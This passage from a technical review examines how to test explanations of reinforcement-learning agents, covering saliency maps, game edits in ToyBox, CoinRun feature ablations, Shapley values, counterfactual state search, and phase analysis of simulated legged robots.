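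Suppose the delivery robot at the junction observes a sign, x₁, which is 1 if the arrow clearly points left and −1 if it clearly points right. It also observes the floor colour, x₂, which is 1 for blue. The logit for turning left is 2x₁ + 0.25x₂, and the logit for turning right is the negative of that. With a clear left arrow and a blue floor, the robot turns left with probability 0.989. The gradient of that probability is 0.043 for the sign and 0.005 for the floor. Both are small, but reversing the arrow would cut the probability to 0.03. If the sign is so faded that x₁ is only 0.1, its gradient is 0.82, 19 times as large. The gradient is largest where the policy is undecided, so a small gradient does not show that an input is unimportant.

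Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps hard to interpret and introduced a larger, more visible change. They blur a small region of the current video frame:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The mask M is strongest at the centre of the region and fades to 0 around it. The saliency of the region is

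S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of logits. Repeating this for every fifth pixel in each direction gives a map of the frame. The same procedure with the critic's value estimate gives a second map, which often highlights different regions from the actor's.

Suppose a blur lowers the robot's reading of the sign from 1 to 0.2. The left logit falls by 1.6 and the right logit rises by 1.6, so S is 2.56. A blur can reveal only a dependence on the detail it removes. Blurring a patch of the blue floor leaves it blue, so S is 0 there, even though the policy uses the floor colour a little.

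*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) applies the same formula to action probabilities instead of logits, which would give the sign a score of 0.04. Greydanus and colleagues preferred logits because the maps looked sharper. But action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If a blur raised both of the robot's logits by 1.6, S computed from logits would again be 2.56, yet the robot would behave the same way. Probabilities are therefore better for finding what would alter the policy, although they hardly change when one action already has a probability near 1.

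### Maps with a known answer

Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on agents that they knew relied on the wrong information. They trained the agents to copy a strong expert and added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's best action. Control agents saw random hints. In all three games, both kinds of agent performed at least as well as the human baselines, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the first group by its focus on the hints.

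This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a strong dependence on a small, isolated cue. Dependence on ordinary game objects is harder to detect, because the objects move together and the agent may infer one from another.

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who correctly chose the control agent as more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. Everyone saw the videos in this order, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing.

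Another check replaces some of the network's parameters with random numbers and draws the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't reveal much about what those parameters learned. The blur score has a weakness here. Suppose the last layer computes the logits by multiplying a list of internal features h by a matrix W, and a blur changes h by Δh. Then S = ½‖WΔh‖². If every entry of W is random and independent, with variance σ², the average score is

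½nσ²‖Δh‖²

where n is the number of actions. A region still gets a high score if blurring it changes the features a lot, even though the random last layer no longer turns those features into sensible actions. With 18 actions and normally distributed entries, the standard deviation of the score is only a third of its average. With a single logit it is 1.4 times the average, so a map based on the chosen action alone depends more on the last layer. A map that fails this check is misleading about the policy, but one that passes may still be wrong, because a map can change with the parameters without being accurate.

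### Testing saliency claims by editing the game

Most researchers who explained agents with saliency maps did not test their explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

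Atrey and colleagues propose stating each claim so that an experiment can contradict it: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which leads to a particular behaviour. They then test these claims by editing the game itself. Their tool, ToyBox, provides versions of several Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. The game then draws the new screen, so the pixels are always consistent with each other, unlike those in a blurred image.

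Atrey and colleagues first examined a well-known behaviour in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. In one frame the tunnel was highly salient, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If so, a tunnel in another place should be about as salient. But when they shifted the bricks, the saliency weakened to the left and strengthened to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

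The result undermines the saliency map as evidence that the agent has a general concept of tunnels. It doesn't show that the agent never aims at tunnels, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went. The agent could have learned to aim at a tunnel in only one part of the wall.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. This may be because the agent uses the score to track its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tried four edits: resetting the score to 0 at intervals, changing it to random numbers, holding it fixed, and making it count down from 3,000. They ran each version 50 times and examined the first 1,000 steps. The edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died earlier, but the score's saliency stayed much the same.

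Atrey and colleagues take this as evidence against explaining behaviour from saliency. In one respect, though, the maps were right. The score display has no effect on the game, yet changing it harmed the agent, and few people would have suspected this without a map. What the maps could not show was how the agent used the score or which changes would hurt it most. With a saliency method that masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, whereas the paper's own table shows that all but one are significant. Even the largest explains less than 8% of the variation.)

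The third test concerned enemies in Amidar, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. For the blur method, recordings of play show this pattern, with correlations between salience and distance of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one correlation remained statistically significant, at −0.13. The other four enemies had fewer edited examples, so a weak effect could have gone unnoticed. Atrey and colleagues describe the results as showing no correlation, but the modest correlation in the recordings strengthens their argument, because it mostly disappeared once they set the distance.

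Their conclusion that saliency maps are useful for exploration but not for explanation seems right. A map can help researchers choose which part of the observation to edit, and the agent's response to the edit then provides the evidence for an explanation.

### Blinding a network to one hazard

In 2020, researchers had more success with the platform game CoinRun, in which an agent has to jump over hazards to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. They traced a PPO agent's value estimate back to features in a middle layer of its network and labelled the features by looking at images that activated them strongly. They then edited the next layer to ignore one feature, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels the agent failed because of each hazard.

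| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

This is stronger evidence than any map because each label predicted a specific kind of failure, and that kind rose sharply while most others stayed the same. The increase for enemies moving right is not surprising, since enemies can turn around.

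However, the explanation was incomplete. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original network failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The edit caused less than half as many failures, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The features came from an analysis of the value estimate, but removing them changed the agent's actions. This was possible because the actor and critic shared every layer except the last.

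These features may have held up better in tests than the tunnel in Breakout because training was more varied. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, the features were much harder to interpret, and the agents completed fewer than two thirds of new levels. They suspect networks develop recognisable features only if training varies the things those features represent, but consider this unproven. An Atari game starts in much the same way every time, so an agent can learn where a tunnel usually appears without learning what a tunnel is.

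### Letting linked features change together

When features depend on one another, Wang and colleagues let them change together, as in the example of the car whose two distances always add up to the same total. They define the importance of feature i as

wᵢ = |a(sᵢ + δ) − a| / δ

where a is the current action and a(sᵢ + δ) is the action the policy would choose if the feature were larger by δ. They average the result for an increase and a decrease. The method needs a causal graph showing which features affect which others, and it learns the strength of these effects from recordings.

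In one artificial example, the action is s₁ − 2s₂² + 3s₃ plus noise, and s₂ is always 2s₁ − 0.14. Suppose s₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This directly raises the action by 0.1, but s₂ also rises, from 0.86 to 1.06, which lowers the action by 0.77. The action therefore falls by 0.67, which gives s₁ an importance of 6.7. A saliency map gives s₁ an importance of 1 because it measures only the direct effect, which raises the action.

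The size of δ matters too. With an increase of 1 instead of 0.1, the importance of s₁ in this example would be 13.9. The problem is worse when the policy switches abruptly between actions. Suppose the car accelerates (1) until it is 10 metres from the end and then brakes (−1). With 10.3 metres left, the importance of the remaining distance is 0 if δ is 0.1 metres, because neither change reaches the switching point. It is 2 if δ is 0.5 metres, 1 if δ is 1 metre and 0.2 if δ is 5 metres.

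Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their car simulation, where more moments counted as important with a larger δ but their scores were lower. They therefore warn against comparing scores from different values of δ, and recommend a small δ that is still large enough to affect the action. Dividing by the highest score puts the peaks on the same scale, but the number of moments that count as important still depends on δ, so a state weight calculated this way would need to be reported with its δ.

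To measure importance over time, Wang and colleagues chain together copies of their model, one for each step, so that a change to an early feature can affect every later state and action. They used action values to measure importance in blackjack. The player's total had about the same importance for the final decision at every earlier step, while earlier actions were less important the longer ago they happened. The total's importance stayed constant mostly because, under the rules of blackjack, an extra point early in the game is still there at the end. Chained importance therefore reflects both how the environment carries a change forward and how the policy responds to it.

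### Dividing the credit between features

Features can mask one another's effects, just as redundant junctions can. Suppose the delivery robot turns left if either the sign or an arrow on the floor points left. When both do, removing only one of them doesn't change the robot's action.

Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the standard formula:

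φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i, n is the number of features, and v(C) is the result when only the features in C are known. The formula gives the average change in the result from revealing feature i, over every possible order of revealing the features. The robot's two arrows each get half the credit, because whichever is revealed first determines the turn.

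Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier uses of Shapley values often confused the three and never really explained outcomes.

Shapley values are the only way of assigning credit to features that satisfies a certain set of axioms, one of which requires that a feature that never changes the result get no credit. But the axioms don't determine what the agent would do when some features are unknown. Beechey and colleagues describe two common ways to fill in the unknown features, and the choice affects the Shapley values when features are correlated.

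Suppose again that the floor is blue exactly where the sign points left, which is at half of all junctions, and that the robot follows only the sign. One approach fills in the missing sign with values that occur with the known floor colour. Knowing that the floor is blue then raises the probability of a left turn from 0.5 to 1, so the sign and the floor each get a credit of 0.25. The other approach fills in the sign without regard to the floor. The sign then gets 0.5 and the floor gets 0, but the calculation includes junctions with a left-pointing sign and no blue floor, which do not exist.

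The second approach is better for finding out which inputs the policy uses, and the first is better for finding out which inputs help an observer predict the policy. Both calculations satisfy the axioms, so the axioms can't be used to choose between them. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million combinations, but approximations are available.

### The smallest edit that changes the action

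*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches for the smallest edit to the state that makes the agent choose a different action. The user describes the state as a list of variables. Changing a number by 1 counts as one step, and so does replacing any category with another. Starting from the current state, the search tries all edits of one step, then continues outwards from every state where the action stays the same. The connected set of states with the same action is called the robustness region. The search needs no access to the policy's internals, and it reports exactly what the policy does in every state it tries.

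They tested the method on Taxi, a small grid game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. In a state where the taxi had reached the passenger, the fully trained agent chose to pick the passenger up. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, but changing the destination did not, which is how a sensible policy should behave. The region contained only three states, compared with nine for an untrained agent, which chose to drive into a wall in the same state.

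In a second state, where the taxi had to drive to the passenger, the region grew from one state halfway through training to 125 at the end. A good policy can therefore have a small region for one action and a large one for another, since the region's size measures how specific a decision is, not how good it is.

Elashkin and Grumberg also call some decisions brittle because the region is small. In one state in an empty MiniGrid room, an agent moved forward, but almost any one-step edit made it turn instead. They say this agent is on a "razor's edge". However, several routes to the goal may be about equally good in an empty room. To show that the decision is fragile in a harmful way, they would have to let the agent continue after the edit and check whether it takes longer or fails.

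The distance between states also depends on the variables the user chooses. Moving the taxi four squares counts as four steps, while moving the passenger to the far corner counts as one if the passenger's location is treated as a category. The smallest edit by this measure may not be the most likely or the most informative.

### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Large language models can turn the results of such methods into fluent explanations, but may add false claims. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, split a draft explanation into separate claims and test the doubtful ones by running the policy on edited states. For example, if the draft attributes the agent's decision to make a stone pickaxe to its interest in iron, the system can remove the iron from the state and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. The system keeps claims that pass,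 removes or rewrites claims that fail, and marks the rest as uncertain or leaves them out.

The researchers tested the method, FAX, on 41 scenarios in Crafter, an open-world survival game. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions about what the agent would do in edited states, and the researchers ran the policy to check them. Predictions based on FAX's explanations were correct 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative. A version that only asked the language model to reconsider its draft scored 18%, no better than leaving the draft alone, although its explanations were nearly as fluent as FAX's.

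This is direct evidence that testing claims against the policy improves explanations and that rereading them does not. The size of the improvement is less certain. FAX checks claims by editing states, so it refines explanations using the same kind of test that the evaluation uses to score them. Each explanation also gets its own test questions, so an explanation that makes simple claims may get easier questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they did not run a control in which another method gets the same number of extra queries to the policy. They also did not test whether the explanations help people.

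A failed test does not always refute a claim. If the agent still makes the pickaxe after the iron disappears, the visible iron probably does not trigger the action. But the agent could have learned to make pickaxes early because they usually lead to iron later, or could be responding to several cues at once.

### Impossible states

Nearly all of these methods can create observations that would never occur. Greydanus and colleagues criticise gradients for this, since following them usually leads away from realistic images. Atrey and colleagues criticise blurs for the same reason, because the game would never draw a screen with one blurred patch. Wang and colleagues object to changing one feature while holding the features that depend on it fixed.

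A network's output for such an observation may be arbitrary because training never corrected it, so it may reveal little about how the agent normally makes decisions. An agent trained against one unchanging background can be very sensitive to changes in it. Hutson and colleagues suspected that their agents' policy gradients had this sensitivity.

Elashkin and Grumberg deliberately allow unreachable states to probe the policy in situations that ordinary runs do not cover. This is reasonable if the purpose is to find weaknesses. A broken sensor could show the robot a left-pointing sign above a red floor, and its owner would want to know what the robot would do. The result is less useful for explaining an ordinary left turn.

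Letting linked features adjust produces more realistic states if the causal graph is right. But if the sign and the floor are linked so that one always follows the other, their effects can't be separated. It makes sense to try both realistic and isolated edits where possible, and to state which edited states the agent could reach. A simulator helps with the realistic edits, but even a correctly drawn ToyBox screen may show a situation the agent never met in training, such as a tunnel on the wrong side of the wall.

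### One action or a whole run

An edit that changes the next action may have no lasting effect. Suppose glare in the corridor always makes the delivery robot steer slightly to one side, but the robot corrects itself one step later. A misleading sign at the junction changes its turn only 20% of the time, but each wrong turn lowers the return by 1.8. The corridor ranks higher by how often the action changes, but the junction ranks higher by the effect on the return. The sign lowers the return by 0.36 on average, while the glare lowers it by almost nothing.

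Most of the methods in this section measure only the next action. Elashkin and Grumberg check whether the agent chooses a different action in the edited state, and Kim and colleagues score explanations the same way, even when the question is about the agent's future plans. The Amidar edits and the CoinRun experiment followed the agent for much longer, so they could connect a dependence on the score or the buzzsaws with early deaths and failed levels.

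How long an edit lasts also matters, especially for agents with memory. Greydanus and colleagues blurred one frame at a time and left the earlier frames unchanged. They found that their Pong agent paid little attention to the ball as it approached, and concluded that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. But an agent that remembers the last few frames can work out where the ball is even if one frame is blurred. To test whether the agent has memorised a sequence or is remembering recent frames, one could hide the ball for longer, or change its path while it is hidden and see whether the paddle still goes to the old place.

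## Comparing weights with phases of behaviour

Robots that walk, run or hop repeat the same few movements, so almost any number computed from a robot's state will rise and fall with them. When a state weight does this, as β did on the hopper, the pattern alone doesn't show that its peaks mark the moments that matter, so researchers need a stricter comparison.

### Ten phases of a running cheetah

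In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) looked for phases in the running of HalfCheetah, a simulated robot with a front and a rear leg. They trained one policy with TD3, kept it fixed, and recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each state is a list of 17 numbers, such as the torso's height and each joint's angle and speed.

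They used UMAP, a method that turns long lists of numbers into points on a plane and keeps similar lists close together. They then grouped nearby points into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, they tried every number from 2 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest conditional entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of steps in cluster i and pᵢⱼ is the probability that the step after it falls in cluster j. A low value means that the current cluster predicts the next one well. Ten clusters gave the lowest value, and Yasui and colleagues call these clusters phases.

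The robot is in the air in phase 0, lands on its front leg in phase 1, pulls in its rear leg in phases 2 and 3, leans back in phase 4 and takes off in phase 5. After phase 5, the robot returned to phase 0 in 51% of cases and went on to phase 6 in 45%, which led to a second landing and take-off in phases 7 to 9. Every other phase had one successor that followed more than 70% of the time.

To find out which features the policy relies on, they fitted an additive model to each phase, predicting the torque on each joint as a sum of curves, one per feature. In phase 0, the height and vertical speed of the torso contributed strongly, along with the thigh angles. When the front leg landed in phase 1, the angle of the front thigh became more important, and the features mostly affected the torque on the front foot.

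The models reproduced between 61% and 90% of the variation in the actions. The fit was worst in phase 1, which Yasui and colleagues attribute to the sudden forces of landing. They argue that a model can show what the policy relies on without matching every torque. That argument is only partly convincing, because the 39% left unexplained in phase 1 could depend on other features, or on combinations of features that a sum of separate curves can't represent.

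To examine the branch after phase 5, they fitted one model to the phase 5 steps that led to phase 0 and another to those that led to phase 6. Pitch velocity, the speed at which the body tips forwards or backwards, contributed much more in the second model. They conclude that the policy uses pitch velocity to switch between the two routes.

However, a feature's average contribution also depends on how much it varies. Suppose the policy always adds half the pitch velocity to a torque. If the velocity typically differs from its average by 0.2 before phase 0 and by 1.0 before phase 6, the contributions are 0.1 and 0.5, although the rule is the same. The branch also may not be a decision by the policy, since a body that tips back quickly may land on its rear leg whatever the policy does. Yasui and colleagues suggest that phases 6 to 9 occur when the agent fails to return to phase 0.

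None of these findings was tested by intervention. In phase 5, an experimenter could show the policy a false pitch velocity while the body moves normally and, separately, change the body's real pitch velocity while the policy still observes the old value. If only the second edit changed the route, the branch would come from the body's mechanics and not from the policy's response to pitch velocity.

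Yasui and colleagues also describe the phases as something the policy has acquired internally. But they clustered the states of the body, not the activity of the network. A bouncing ball also moves in regular phases without a policy, so finding phases in the body's states doesn't show that the policy has acquired them internally.

### How much the phases depend on the method

Two months later, the same team reported in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026) that this method did not find consistent phases for two other simulated robots, Ant and Walker2D. They explain that the entropy can fall simply because phases get longer. Suppose a gait has four phases of ten steps each. The robot stays in its current phase at nine steps in ten, and the entropy is 0.33. Merging the phases into two of twenty steps lowers the entropy to 0.20, although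 the movement is no more regular.

Their new method also clusters on the current action, the next state and the next action. It chooses the number of phases with the help of a different score,

C = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢᵢ) maxⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢⱼ

which is high when the robot leaves each phase quickly and always for the same successor. The score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant, from 0.78 to 0.85 for HalfCheetah and from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new method uses this score to choose the phases. The score also has the opposite bias from the entropy. A perfectly regular gait scores 1 if each phase lasts one step, but only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if each lasts ten.

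With the original method, the number of HalfCheetah phases averaged 8.0 over ten random seeds, with a spread of 1.8, so the ten phases in the first study were only one possible result. Yasui and colleagues describe one trained policy per robot, so the seeds probably vary the analysis and not the training. Most HalfCheetah phases last about one step. In the first study, the robot landed on its front leg about 620 times in 5,000 steps, or once every eight steps, so a phase is little more than a position in the gait cycle.

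Foot contact is a simpler way to define phases. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) sorted the states of a simulated Spot, a four-legged robot, by how many feet were on the ground. They compared 15 policies that used ordinary networks with 15 that used SimBa, a design with normalised inputs and shortcut connections. Each group had three network sizes, with five training seeds per size.

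For each policy, they estimated the number of independent ways in which its actions respond to small changes in the observations. SimBa policies had 1.36 more such ways when at most one foot was on the ground than when three or four were. For ordinary networks, the difference was 0.11. The two designs had nearly the same average over all states, at 9.77 and 9.85. The difference between phases was near 0 for both designs at the start of training, so SimBa's larger difference developed during training.

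This is a much better basis for a claim about phases than a single policy, but the result depended on how Tommaselli and colleagues scaled the observations. In raw units, the differences were 0.30 and −0.08, and the gap between the designs was no longer statistically significant. The group with three or four feet down also includes robots that had been told to stand still. The measure describes how varied the policy's responses are, not how much a state matters.

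### Why a repeating pattern is weak evidence

If a gait repeats exactly every T steps, the state at time t + T is the same as the state at time t. Any function f of the state must then repeat as well:

f(sₜ₊ₜ₀) = f(sₜ), where t₀ = T

When a gait repeats exactly, any function of the state repeats with it, including the knee angle, β and the output of a network with random parameters. Real gaits vary a little from one cycle to the next, but a smooth function of the state then varies only a little too. The hopper's β would therefore have shown a cycle even if it had learned nothing. The timing of the peaks within the cycle still needs explaining, as does whether they fall at the same point in separately trained agents.

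In other fields, interpretability tests have sometimes given similar scores for trained and untrained networks. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, a 2025 study of molecule-building policies, simple models predicted a molecule's drug-likeness from the network's internal features. They scored 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with an untrained copy. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores for explanations of language models do not always distinguish trained networks from random ones.

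### Lining up a weight with the movement

For a fair comparison, the experimenter needs to define the phases without looking at the weight, since they could otherwise easily draw the boundaries around its peaks. For a legged robot, they can choose one threshold for ground contact and use it for every agent. The same approach would work for other state weights, such as the variance of action values that Karino and colleagues calculated for Walker2d.

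The next step is to align the cycles. Suppose one hopper takes 20 time steps per cycle and another takes 22. If both start together, they are ten steps apart after five cycles, and averaging them would mix the peaks of one with the troughs of the other. The experimenter can instead define each cycle as running from one touchdown of the foot to the next, and measure time as a percentage of the cycle. If the time on the ground varies, rescaling the ground and flight parts separately will line up the take-offs too.

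The plot should then show the average weight at each point, with one band for the spread across cycles and another for the spread across training seeds. A thousand cycles from one agent describe that agent precisely, but they don't show how the weights vary between training runs. Each agent's curve is also worth showing, because the average will be almost flat if every agent has a strong peak in a different place.

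### Shifted and untrained controls

A time-shifted control slides the weight along the trajectory and checks whether its match with the phases gets worse. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) uses this idea to test statistically whether two series are unrelated. That test is unsuited to a gait, because the weight and the phase both depend on the state and are almost certainly related. The control can still show how precisely the peaks line up.

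The following numbers are invented. A hopper's cycle lasts ten steps, and its foot is on the ground for steps 1 to 4. The average β is 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 on the ground, then 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in the air. The table shows what happens when the experimenter shifts the "ground" label along the cycle.

| Shift in steps | Steps labelled "ground" | Average β there | Average β elsewhere | Difference |
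|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 2–5 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 3–6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 6–9 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 1–4 of the next cycle | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The correct alignment gives the largest difference of the ten possible shifts, but if the peak were equally likely to fall anywhere, this would happen by chance one time in ten. Recording another thousand cycles would not lower this chance, because a shift of ten steps restores the original alignment. Neighbouring shifts are also not independent evidence. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) describes the same problem in brain recordings, where small shifts leave a slowly changing signal almost the same.

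Training more agents helps. If a meaningless weight is equally likely to peak at any step, the probability that five separately trained hoppers would all have their largest difference at shift 0 by chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That assumption may be false. Joint speeds change abruptly at touchdown, so even a random network's weights might tend to peak there. If they did so 80% of the time, all five agents would show this peak by chance in 33% of cases.

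An untrained control measures this tendency. The experimenter records states from a trained hopper, since an untrained one would fall over instead of hopping, and feeds them to many β networks with random parameters. Random networks may produce much flatter curves, so the comparison should consider where the peaks occur as well as how high they are.

### Intervening phase by phase

A peak could reflect how hard the values are to learn, even if it recurs across seeds and is absent from untrained networks. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how networks change during training, recommends treating explanations as hypotheses that predict which interventions would change a model's behaviour. Testing a phase this way means intervening during it and comparing the result with that of the same intervention outside it.

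Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, came close to such a test. They calculated how strongly each input affected the actions of a simulated four-legged robot. Within each cycle of trotting or bounding, the most important input alternated between the joint positions and the velocity of the body. They also trained new policies without some of the key inputs, and these policies performed much worse or often failed to learn. This shows that the robot needs the inputs to learn the skill, but not that a finished policy needs each input at the moment when it affects the actions most. Testing that would require removing the input from a finished policy during one phase only.

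Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, studied a robot arm whose policy follows written instructions. They divided a successful run into phases wherever the arm's actions changed, then reran the task from the start, replacing one type of input during selected phases. The most important input changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks.

Their results also show why testing one phase at a time is not enough. For pairs of inputs that could partly substitute for each other, the later input contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when the earlier one was missing. The arm could complete the task without returning to its original path, so it makes sense to record both the movement and the outcome.

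The effect of an intervention can also depend on when it happens within a phase. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, disturbed the memory of a policy while its four-legged robot was walking. The disturbance shifted the rhythm of the gait at one moment, but not when they repeated it at a later moment. A single test per phase could therefore be misleading, so it is better to intervene at several random moments.

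### A test of the hopper claim

Thodoroff and colleagues claim that β is high when the hopper makes important decisions at take-off and landing. To test this, an experimenter could train at least ten hoppers with different seeds and define the phases before plotting β. Landing could be the first quarter of each ground contact, take-off the last quarter, and flight the time without contact. After running the shifted and untrained controls, the experimenter would add the same small torque for two steps at random moments in each phase and let the policy continue. They would then compare the return with that of an undisturbed run from the same state.

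The loss of return will also rise and fall with the gait, so a match between β and the loss in one hopper could be a coincidence. Differences between hoppers are more informative. If β marks important decisions, each hopper should be most vulnerable in the phase where its own β peaks, whether that is landing or flight.

Testing whether a different value would alter the policy requires the earlier comparison of training runs with and without edits to the critic. The edits should cover brief windows of equal length, because editing a whole phase would shift the values of a state and its successor together and barely change the advantage. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising both values by 1 changes the one-step advantage by only −0.01.

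| Result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| β peaks at take-off and landing in most trained hoppers, but rarely in untrained networks | Supports a learned pattern, though not yet a link to the policy |
| Untrained networks peak in the same places | Counts against it, because the movement alone could produce the peaks |
| The peaks move when the experimenter trains new critics for the same actor | Counts against it, because the policy has not changed |
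| Disturbances cost more where β is high, even in hoppers with unusual peaks | Supports the idea that β marks important decisions |
| Disturbances cost more on the ground in every hopper, wherever β peaks | Counts against it, because contact predicts the loss and β does not |
| Value edits change the policy more where β is high | Supports the original question about giving a state a different value |

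The results could easily be mixed. Disturbances on the ground might reduce the return more than disturbances in flight for every hopper, and β might peak on the ground in most of them only because the expected return changes quickly at touchdown. The few hoppers whose β peaks elsewhere would then be the most useful to study.
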